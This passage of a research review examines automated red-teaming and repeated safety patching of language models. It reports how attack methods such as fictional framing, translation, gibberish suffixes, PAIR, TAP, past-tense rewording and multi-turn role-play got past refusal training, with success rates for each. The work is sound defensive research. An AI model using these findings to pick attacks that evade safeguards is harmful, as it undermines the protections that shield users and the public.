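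GRPO can even train the attacker to stop using an exploit that works. In a hypothetical example, an attacker writes 16 attacks for one goal, eight framed as fiction and eight as translation requests. Five of the fictional attacks and three of the translation requests succeed. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The average advantage is +0.25 for the fictional attacks and −0.25 for the translation requests. Training therefore makes translation requests rarer, even though three of the eight worked.

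Suppose that this continues until 98% of the attacks are fictional. The developers then patch the defender to resist all fictional attacks, but translations still succeed half the time. The attacker's success rate drops to 1%, so the patch looks almost perfect. An attacker that split its attempts equally between the two methods would succeed 25% of the time. The narrow attacker may recover, because a lone success is weighted so heavily, but about 85% of its groups of 16 would contain no success at all. A short rerun could easily end before it recovered.

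### Three attackers over twelve patches

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this narrowing through repeated patches. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The experiment had three separate runs of 12 rounds, and each round consisted of two attacker updates followed by one patch. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. It was rewarded only for success, as judged by an automated classifier.

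The patches used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two replies. Each patch trained the model on at most 64 successful attacks, where the preferred reply was a short refusal, and 32 harmless requests, where it was a normal answer.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers. If d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks for request b after u updates, the retained diversity is

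Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

summed over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Tava tested these attacks on a frozen copy of the original defender, so that changes in their success rate would reflect the attacker alone.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained diversity, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
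| Retained diversity, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retained diversity, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three attackers became much more successful and lost more than a third of their diversity, but an attacker can improve considerably before its diversity falls. By round 4, the first attacker succeeded on 42% of first attempts and had lost no diversity.

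The attackers also improved against the defenders that were receiving the patches. Their median success rate in training rose from 4.2% over the first three attacker updates to 40.1% over the last three. This is recurrence, since twelve patches did not stop the rise. But it is a weak test of patching, because the attackers started with almost no skill and much of the rise comes from learning to attack at all. Each patch was also only about 12 training steps. Over a whole run, the attacker took about ten times as many steps as the defender, in batches of the same size.

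The mix of successful attacks changed too. Tava used a program to sort them into seven families. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, summary or piece of code, made up 65% of the untrained attackers' successes, of which there were only 20. That share fell to 53% over the first three updates and 16% over the last three. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from none to 14% and then 63% over the same periods. Attempts to override the defender's instructions fell from 30% to 8%.

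The attackers' move to hypothetical framing may have little to do with patches closing off another family. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also settled on fiction, and they had trained it against a fixed, unpatched defender. The size of the move also varied between runs. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families each made up between 17% and 30%. The third attacker had lost just as much diversity by Tava's measure, so a developer who only counted families would have missed the loss.

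Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from attacks getting longer. The average attack grew from a little over 200 characters to between 258 and 431, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the retained diversity at the final checks was 0.68 to 0.72. All three uncertainty intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so some loss remains after the adjustment, but it is no longer certain to be at least a quarter. The adjustment is also rough, because nearly all the late attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest of three length bands, which had no upper limit. Length does not explain the change in families, since hypothetical framing became more common among short, medium and long attacks.

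Tava ended the experiment early, partly because of the budget, after seeing diversity drop clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Stopping then makes the result look firmer than it is, because diversity fluctuated during the runs. In the first run, it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but from the same attackers and for the same requests. Tava did not use the requests reserved for a final test.

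### Narrowing without any patches

The patches could have caused the narrowing by leaving the attacker fewer attacks that worked. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested this with three new runs from the same starting point. One repeated the original setup, one never patched the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

The attacker that faced the unpatched defender lost diversity first. After 12 updates it had kept 0.50 of its diversity, compared with 0.89 for the attacker that faced a patched defender. After 24 updates the two had kept almost the same amount, 0.52 and 0.55. The patches seem to have delayed the loss by about six updates without preventing it. Halving the learning rate slowed the loss further, with 0.71 of diversity left after 24 updates, but this attacker was also less successful.

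There was only one run of each kind, so the delay could be partly luck. The first two runs had identical settings until the first patch, yet they differed by 0.16 just before it. The finding that narrowing doesn't require patches is more secure, because one attacker that narrows against an unchanging defender is enough to show it.

The records also fit the reward-based explanation. In each of the 72 attacker updates from the three original runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so training on success favoured a narrower set from the beginning. Late in the new co-trained run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common opening. But their average advantage was negative for several updates, so the attacker was learning to avoid them, much as in the invented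 translation example.

Tava never tested whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing, so this is not proof. One expected link was also weak in the original runs, where families over-represented among the successes did not reliably become more common in the next batch. The judge may just be biased toward some kinds of answer, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

In the follow-up, Tava also matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. In the co-trained run, this advantage was 14.1 points right after a patch and 12.7 points when the defender had not changed since the last batch. The advantage should have shrunk after each patch if the patches had also blocked attacks similar to old exploits. Attacks similar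 to successful ones were still more likely to succeed after a patch, which is consistent with the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument.

But these patches may have been too small to block much. By the later rounds, the defender had learned to favour the refusals in its training pairs almost perfectly, yet the co-trained attacker still succeeded 57 to 65% of the time near the end of training. The other attacker did about as well against the defender that was never patched (51 to 67%). The patches probably had some effect, because the co-trained attacker was the stronger of the two. It succeeded on 84% of attempts against the original defender, compared with 67% for the other attacker, though on a different set of requests. A patch with far more than 12 training steps might give a different result.

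### Two remedies that failed

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing in AdvGRPO, their method for co-training an attacker and a defender with GRPO. The two models take turns training for ten steps each, and half of the defender's training requests are harmless, to limit over-refusal. Their best defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench test requests, down from 18.8% before training. It still answered 94% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 96% before.

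It did much less well on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that circulated among users, where its failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. A defender trained with a rival co-training method, AdvGame, had the same failure rate on HarmBench but only 10.3% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker was too narrow to prepare the defender for unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The results do show that training rewards can be misleading. The attacker's and defender's rewards levelled off after about 500 steps, as they might if few weaknesses remained, but old public jailbreaks still worked about a quarter of the time.

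Two remedies were tried on attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. Both act on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's choice of the next word fragment is. Entropy falls as an attacker narrows its range of attacks, so keeping it high might preserve variety.

The first remedy adds a bonus for entropy over the first five word fragments, where an attack usually establishes its approach. The bonus grows when the attacker is performing poorly. A maximum weight of 0.15 made the output incoherent. A maximum of 0.1 kept the attacker's choices more varied, but the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. When the researchers read the attacks, they found more kinds of setting, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacks still placed the request in a harmless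 fictional or professional scenario.

The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, adjusts weights instead of adding a bonus. It estimates which word fragments would raise entropy during an update and which would lower it, then weights them so that the two effects cancel out. This kept entropy stable and left the success rate at 83.8%, but the distance between attacks stayed at 0.30, and the attacker kept writing about thrillers and crime novels. The method had little to correct because the two effects were already nearly balanced.

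Both remedies act on the choice of words, and an attacker can word the same trick in many ways. Hong and colleagues had similarly found that more random sampling and an entropy bonus made the attacks differ more but barely increased the range of weaknesses they covered. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a reward for using different strategies. They also propose training it against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, but they tested neither idea.

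### Rewarding variety

Hong and colleagues add two novelty terms to the attacker's reward for success. These terms reward an attack for differing from earlier attacks in training, one in wording and the other in meaning. Repeating an exploit makes it less novel, so its total reward falls even if it works every time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, by contrast, limits the attacker's success if that model is bad at attacking.

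In a first test, the attacker and the defender were both GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The attacker with the novelty reward drew about as many toxic responses as one trained on success alone, and its attacks were much more diverse. Against models trained to follow instructions, its attacks were more successful and more diverse. This is good evidence that an attacker can vary its attacks without succeeding less often. However, the researchers measured diversity in almost the same two ways that they rewarded it, and neither measure shows whether two attacks use the same method.

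Beutel and colleagues first had a language model write many goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, so the attacker couldn't satisfy them all by causing one easy kind of failure. They found that an attacker trained this way still tended to learn only a few tactics. They therefore had it make a series of attempts at each goal with its earlier attempts in view, and rewarded it for succeeding in a way that differed from them. Their measure of difference gives more weight to an attack's style or tactics than to its subject. They report that, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, the resulting attacks were effective and considerably more diverse than those produced by earlier general methods.

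Quality-diversity search is a form of evolutionary search that maintains variety by keeping the best attack in a separate slot for each combination of features, such as a topic and a method. A very successful attack that uses fiction can't displace a weaker one that uses translation, because they occupy different slots. But the search's designers have to choose the features, so it has no slot reserved for a method they didn't think of. Beutel and colleagues point out that Rainbow Teaming, which works in this general way, finds diverse attacks but needs more of this human preparation.

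A reward for variety can also make training unstable. Padmakumar and colleagues added one that favours attacks unlike a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one set-up, success fell slightly on familiar kinds of goal but rose on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. But when they added the same reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals. They couldn't explain why and lacked the computing power to investigate. They had given variety and success equal weight, so a different balance might have prevented the collapse.

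Their reward also differs from Hong and colleagues' in what it discourages. Because the comparison set never changes, an attacker could in principle find one attack unlike anything in the set and repeat it without losing any reward. A novelty reward that keeps adding the attacker's own output to the comparison set gives less reward for repeated attacks.

All of these experiments rewarded the attacker for variety and kept the defender fixed, so they don't show whether patches built from more varied attacks would hold up better. The choice of reward would also affect any test of the nearness prediction, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to stay with attacks that worked before, while one rewarded for differing from its past attempts moves away from them.

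## How far a patch reaches beyond the attacks it was trained on

A patch contains a limited number of attacks (at most 64 in each of Tava's), but even one harmful request can be disguised in practically endless ways. Whether an attacker finds another exploit close to the old one therefore depends on how the defender generalises from those examples.

In the simplest kind of patch, developers fine-tune the model on attacks paired with refusals, adjusting its weights to make those refusals more likely. Preference training, which Tava used, makes the refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the defender generates its own replies and can be rewarded both for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests. Other methods need no written attacks because they change the numbers that represent a request inside the model and train it to refuse despite the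 change.

### The worst case and its approximations

All of these methods approximate the same problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ in N(x) of L(θ, x̂, y) ].

Here θ is the defender's weights, x is a harmful request and y is the reply it should get. N(x) is the set of disguised versions of x that the training considers. The loss L is large when the defender is likely to answer the disguised request x̂ harmfully, and E is the average over requests. The maximisation corresponds to the attacker's search for the disguise that works best against the current defender, and the minimisation corresponds to the patch, which changes the weights to make that disguise fail.

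If developers could solve this exactly and get the loss close to zero, no disguise in N(x) would work on those requests. Real patches can fail because the search misses the best disguise in N(x) or because the next attacker uses one outside N(x).

Fine-tuning on stored attacks, with or without preference pairs, searches for the strongest attack only once, before the defender is patched. Co-training repeats the search as the defender changes, but an attacker that tries only a narrow range of attacks is poor at finding the strongest one. The search is also slow because prompts are made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this slowness as the reason for moving the search inside the model.

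A language model converts each word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous adversarial training, which searches for attacks among these numbers instead of among words. Such a search usually changes the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, shrinks the total change if it exceeds a fixed size ε, and repeats. N(x) is then a ball of radius ε around the original request. The paper reports that this search is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for text.

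*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the same idea deeper in the network, perturbing the internal activations that earlier layers compute from the text and later layers turn into a reply. In both methods, most of the perturbed requests match no text that anyone could type. Training a defender to resist them is meant to make it resist real attacks too.

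### What several patches have in common

Armstrong argued in reply to the original argument that a system could learn more from its patches than they literally forbid. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the list of forbidden colours grows. Armstrong wants the robot to infer from what the prohibitions have in common that it shouldn't break vases at all. He points out that even the first rule requires some learning, because it has to cover white vases in every place and every kind of light.

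Armstrong also considers a harder case, in which a robot given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He doesn't claim that this would work, but asks whether enough patches could teach a system most of the other patches people would want, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Armstrong writes that he no longer really agrees with the post.

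One commenter defended the idea by arguing that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one.

Suppose that every attack used to patch a language model ends in a string of gibberish. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests however they are disguised, but it could also learn to refuse anything that ends in gibberish, which is simpler and fits the examples equally well. More varied attacks would rule out the narrow rule, but only harmless requests in the training data can rule out refusing everything. On this view, how far a patch reaches depends on which wrong rules its examples exclude.

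### A defence trained on gibberish

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this test in *HarmBench* with a defence called R2D2. R2D2 trains a model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make a harmful answer more likely. The final string usually looks like gibberish. Finding one string for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

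R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks. Before each update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five more search steps against the current defender, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors. Searching for all 4,000 training attacks from scratch would have taken about ten times as much computation.

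The defender learns by reducing

−log(1 − p(t | x̂)) − log p(refusal | x̂) + the loss on ordinary conversations,

where p(t | x̂) is the probability that it gives the harmful text t in response to the attack x̂. The first term is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and only 0.01 when it is 1%, so training concentrates on attacks that still work.

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr, a model built from the same base model without this defence. The figures are the share of test attacks that succeeded.

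| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes (GCG), used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Persuasive rewording | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| The same with a branching search (TAP) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 did better against all the attacks they tried, including several other methods that search for odd strings of characters. But it improved only slightly against persuasive rewording, PAIR and TAP, which all disguise a request by rewriting it in fluent language. The researchers concluded that training may need several kinds of attack.

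The comparison probably makes the patch look wider than it was. Nobody had trained Zephyr to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with about two thirds of the undisguised requests, while R2D2 complied with 14%. Some of R2D2's advantage against human jailbreaks may therefore come from learning to refuse at all, which ordinary safety training would also have taught it. Rewriting the requests with TAP raised the success rate against R2D2 from 14% to 61%, but made almost no difference for Zephyr, which already complied with most of them undisguised.

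### A change of tense

A few months later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tried a much simpler disguise. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past, and made up to 20 attempts at each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 23% to 98% for R2D2. With a stricter judge, it reached 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. The extra attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

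Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that similar safety training tends to carry over to other languages. But putting a refused request in the past tense can get a model to answer it, even though this changes far fewer words than translation does. A model can represent two requests very differently even when their wording is similar. Requests in the future tense also worked, but less often (61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history.

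They also compared two OpenAI models, using the stricter judge. Gibberish suffixes that other researchers had optimised on a different model worked for 47% of requests on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o. Putting the requests in the past tense worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently blocked the known suffix attack without making the model safer against past-tense requests. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in many ways besides their patches.

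Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to patch the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, varying the number from about 900 to about 19,000. They measured over-refusal as the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused.

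| Attacks as a share of the training data | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch easily fixed the vulnerability, even for requests the model hadn't seen in training. But the test used the same rewording as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to recognize disguised requests in general. A patched model might still comply with requests reworded in the future tense.

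OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on safety policies, and both work through a request before answering. Requests phrased in the past tense still succeeded on 84% of goals with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, although the answers tended to be less specific.

### Making many attacks from one

Developers who know how an exploit works can generate similar attacks themselves instead of waiting for an attacker to find them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a project with researchers from Anthropic, tested how well developers could adapt a defence after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. In its main technique, called jailbreak proliferation, a language model summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then writes new attacks in the same style for other harmful goals. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to generate such attacks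 for each strategy.

They tested six strategies, such as nesting a request in another task or writing it in code. For each, they also prepared variants that the defence had not been given. For example, the defence might be given requests nested in a table or a computer script and then tested on one nested in a paragraph, or given one cipher and tested on another.

The best of their five defences fine-tuned a separate classifier to read each prompt first and block suspected attacks, leaving the language model unchanged. After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, attacks with the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often and the unseen variants 93.6% less often, averaged over three language models. Across both kinds of test, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed example, compared with 1.3% when it also trained on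 the generated examples.

Another defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, is the closest of the five to Yudkowsky's penalties with a definite boundary. It cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the strategies it had seen but did considerably worse on the variants. The trained classifier lost much less effectiveness on them. This is fairly good evidence for Armstrong's idea on a small scale, since a system that learns from examples blocked variants that the written patterns missed.

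The variants still belonged to the same six families, and Peng and colleagues chose them in advance. They say more research is needed on whether an attacker who knows how the defence works could find a disguise that the generated examples don't cover. Their approach also requires developers to notice an exploit before it does much damage, and they acknowledge that it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could cause great harm.

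### Combining two kinds of attack

Xhonneux and colleagues found that robustness to perturbed embeddings can carry over to real text. *MixAT* (2025) tested how far, using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and a range of attacks. On the small open model Llama 3-8B, continuous adversarial training cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes from 47.5% to 7.5%. But TAP's success rate stayed at 47.5%, and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%.

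Training on perturbations within a ball around the original request covers a huge number of small changes, but a rewritten request can have entirely different words and a different length, which puts it far outside the ball. MixAT therefore first rewrites the request in one of 40 styles of persuasion, then searches for perturbations around the rewritten version. It does this for half of its training batches and perturbs the original request in the rest.

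The table shows results for Zephyr. The fourth column is the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded, where one of the tests is the undisguised request. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

| Training | Persuasive rewording | Gibberish suffixes | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
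|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewording only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and the model trained only on persuasive rewording have almost opposite weaknesses, since each resists the kind of attack it was trained on and remains vulnerable to the other kind. An attacker who can try everything succeeds equally often against both. This supports recurrence, but the attack that gets through belongs to a family the developers left out and isn't especially near the one they patched.

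MixAT's protection extends further. TAP, PAIR and another automated method all failed against it, although it was not trained on any of them. All three use fluent language, like the persuasive rewording it was trained on, so they may be fairly close to the attacks used in its training. Its remaining weakness is the suffix attack, which is less similar to those attacks.

Combining the two kinds of attack in one example also did better than alternating between them, which left at least one attack succeeding on 22.5% of requests. Training only on reworded requests had another drawback, since 17.5% of undisguised requests then succeeded. MixAT suggests that a defender can become weaker against undisguised requests if they are rare in its training.

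The attacks also have to be updated as the model learns to resist them. In a version of MixAT that generated all its attacks against the original model and never updated them, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3. *MixAT* gives the 12.5% figure elsewhere as 15%, which is the value in the table; the difference is one request out of 40. With so few requests, a gap of 5 or 10 percentage points could be due to chance, but the difference between R2D2 and the reworded training is far too large for that.

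The same caution applies to comparisons between papers. *MixAT* reports that TAP succeeded against R2D2 on 15% of requests, while *HarmBench*, which used a much larger and more varied set of harmful goals, reports success in 60.8% of cases. How well R2D2 resists any particular attack is therefore uncertain, though both papers found that some fluent attacks still worked after suffix training.

### The price of a wide patch

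A model can resist a whole group of similar attacks by refusing every request that resembles them, including harmless ones. R2D2 seems to have done this to a large extent. It answered only a third of the XSTest requests and 12 of 40 other simple questions phrased like harmful ones. An earlier test of its general conversation skills by Mazeika and colleagues did not reveal this over-refusal. R2D2 scored 6.0, modestly below the 6.5 of a similar model.

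Training data can also leave out requests that fall between attacks and ordinary conversations. R2D2 learned from attacks and ordinary conversations, so its training would have done little to discourage it from refusing everything in between. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender, by contrast, received harmless requests in half of its training and still answered 94% of the harmless requests that looked harmful. The classifier in *Rapid Response* also refused hardly any more harmless requests after its patch, but Peng and colleagues measured this on ordinary user conversations, which don't test how it handles harmless requests that resemble the attacks. They had also trained the classifier on conversations from the same collection, which probably improved its result.

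Patches can also damage a model's abilities. When *MixAT* applied latent adversarial training to Zephyr, one version hardly reduced the success of the rewriting attacks. Another reduced it considerably, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 23%, about what guessing would achieve. These results may reflect poor settings more than the method itself. A Llama 3 model that other researchers trained with the same method and released did much better, and *MixAT* could not reproduce that model's results with the public code.

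Developers can adjust the strength of some patches after training. MixAT stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. Multiplying those weights by a number λ weakens or strengthens the patch. Attack success fell as λ rose from 0 to 1.5. Between about 0.5 and 1, the patch protected the model well with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 the model refused far too often.

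The tradeoff between robustness and over-refusal varies, however. In the past-tense experiment, the model with 2% attacks in its training data refused 6% of harmless requests and failed on 24% of past-tense attacks. Llama 3-8B did worse on both, at 19% and 27%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve the balance further.

Adding a second kind of attack to training can make a model both more robust and less likely to refuse harmless requests. When *MixAT* added suffixes to the training of Llama 3, the share of requests with at least one successful attack fell from 25% to 15%, and the share of XSTest requests that the model answered rose from 40% to 48%. Qwen2.5-14B changed in the same direction. Zephyr also became more robust, but it answered fewer harmless requests (56% instead of 74%). The Llama and Qwen results are consistent with more varied attacks teaching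 a model a better rule instead of just a broader one, but the effect is small and did not appear in all three models.

Even the improved models refused about half of the harmless requests, whereas the original Llama 3 and Qwen models had answered at least 98% of them. Qwen's score on a test of open-ended conversation also fell from 85 to 62 with MixAT, or to 67 with the added suffixes. Its multiple-choice results barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the patch had done almost no harm.

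## What happened over several rounds in open language models

Most experiments on how far a patch reaches apply only one patch. The predictions about recurrence and nearness concern repeated patching, and researchers have now run several rounds of attack and patching on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results are hard to compare because they tested different things after each patch. Some sent the old prompts again, others let the attacker search again, and very few did both.

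### Old prompts and new searches

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) ran four rounds with an attacker and a defender that both started as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with basic training in following instructions. The attacker learned to write prompts similar to the harmful ones it was given. In each round, it started from the prompts that had worked in the previous round, then trained on its new successes. The defender trained on its own answers to the attacker's prompts, but only on those that two automated scorers rated as both safe and helpful.

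The table shows how often the defender gave an unsafe answer.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fixed prompts from Anthropic's collection | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the retrained attacker | not given | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The main result is that the success rate of 752 fixed prompts, which people had written for the project, fell by 84.7%, from 31.4% to 4.8%. In the second round, the attacker's new prompts succeeded slightly more often than in the first, even though the rate on the fixed prompts dropped by a third. A developer who stopped there and looked only at the attacker's results would have concluded that patching achieved nothing.

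By the fourth round, the attacker's new prompts succeeded about a third as often as in the first. This attacker writes variations on its own past successes, so it mostly tries prompts similar to those the defender has just learned to resist. The decline suggests that the patches also blocked many of these similar prompts, but it is weak evidence about how well the defender resists very different ones. Ge and colleagues stopped because the attacker no longer found enough successful prompts to train the next round. They expected further progress to require other attack methods or human red teamers.

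The safety scorer that selected the defender's training answers also scored the answers in these tests, so the defender may have partly learned to write answers that the scorer overrates. Human raters found a smaller improvement on the fixed prompts, from 17.2% unsafe answers to 8.0%. There are no human ratings for the attacker's new prompts.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) reports both kinds of rate, though for only one patch. Its quality-diversity search keeps one prompt for each of 100 combinations of risk and attack style. The researchers ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of the resulting prompts and held back the other 300. The held-back prompts succeeded 92% of the time before the patch and 0.3% afterwards. When the researchers ran the search again on the patched model, for the same 2,000 steps, the new prompts succeeded 39% of the time.

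The model hadn't seen the 300 prompts in training, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden prompts. But a search that could adapt to the patch still had a 39% success rate, down from 92%. This drop is a fairer measure of the patch than the fall to 0.3%, because the method and the number of steps stayed the same. The researchers expected more rounds to make the model more robust, but did not run them.

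*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models. An independent red team attacked each candidate model, partly by hand and partly with an automated tool, and the developers used the team's findings to build training data for the next candidate. After several rounds (the paper doesn't give the number), harmful answers to a set of the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. This measure is closer to a replay rate than a rerun rate, because it compares the models on the same prompts, which came from the team whose findings had shaped the training.

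They don't report how often new attacks succeeded after each round, but the red team tested a later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE. Common jailbreaks mostly failed, while a role-play spread over several messages got the model to produce violent content and hate speech in all four languages tested. This is evidence that failures recurred, but it doesn't show how common they were.

### More successes, weaker answers

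Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, followed both sides through three rounds and scored how useful the harmful answers were. Their attacker, the 14-billion-parameter model Hermes 4, received no examples of jailbreaks. It had to discover its own methods by GRPO, with the reward

R = S × I.

S is the StrongREJECT score of the defender's answer, from 0 for a refusal to 1. I measures how fully the answer serves the original request. Multiplying the two keeps an attack from scoring well by simply turning the request into something harmless. An attack that gets a detailed answer (S = 0.9) to the wrong question (I = 0.1) scores only 0.09.

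Each patch to the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, had two stages. In the first, the researchers trained it with GRPO on about 800 undisguised harmful requests and 800 successful attacks. The model usually refused every time or complied every time when given the same prompt, so most groups of replies had little contrast to learn from. But the share of these attacks that it refused still rose from 0% to 48%. In the second stage, the researchers sampled many replies from the resulting model and fine-tuned it on its best refusals, along with refusals of undisguised requests and ordinary helpful answers.

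They tested each defender with five attack methods not used in training: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm), PAP (persuasive rewording) and translation. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over two sets of 100 harmful requests.

| | Unpatched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
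| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean of the five | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

In successive rounds, the patches cut the remaining mean score by 43%, 40% and 29%. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the contest is converging. That may be right, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the score would approach zero or level off above it.

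PAIR remained the most successful method, probably because it adapts to the defender's refusals. On requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's attacks both before and after the first patch. The whole drop in score, from 0.705 to 0.565, came from less convincing or less specific answers. Yet when the researchers sent the same patched defender a public set of stored PAIR attacks, none succeeded. A different judge scored that test, and there is no figure for the unpatched model, but the result is another reason not to rely on stored attacks.

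Translation attacks on the JailbreakBench requests became more successful after the first patch. Refusals fell from 92% to 77%, and the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. It was still 0.104 after the third patch. The scores are low, but the first patch seems to have created a small weakness that later patches did not repair. A second defender, patched with different attacks, had almost the same problem, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

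The attacker's results are mixed. In each round, the researchers continued training the attacker against the defender from the previous round, so rounds 2 and 3 in effect rerun the attack after the first and second patches. They did not run the attacker again after the third patch.

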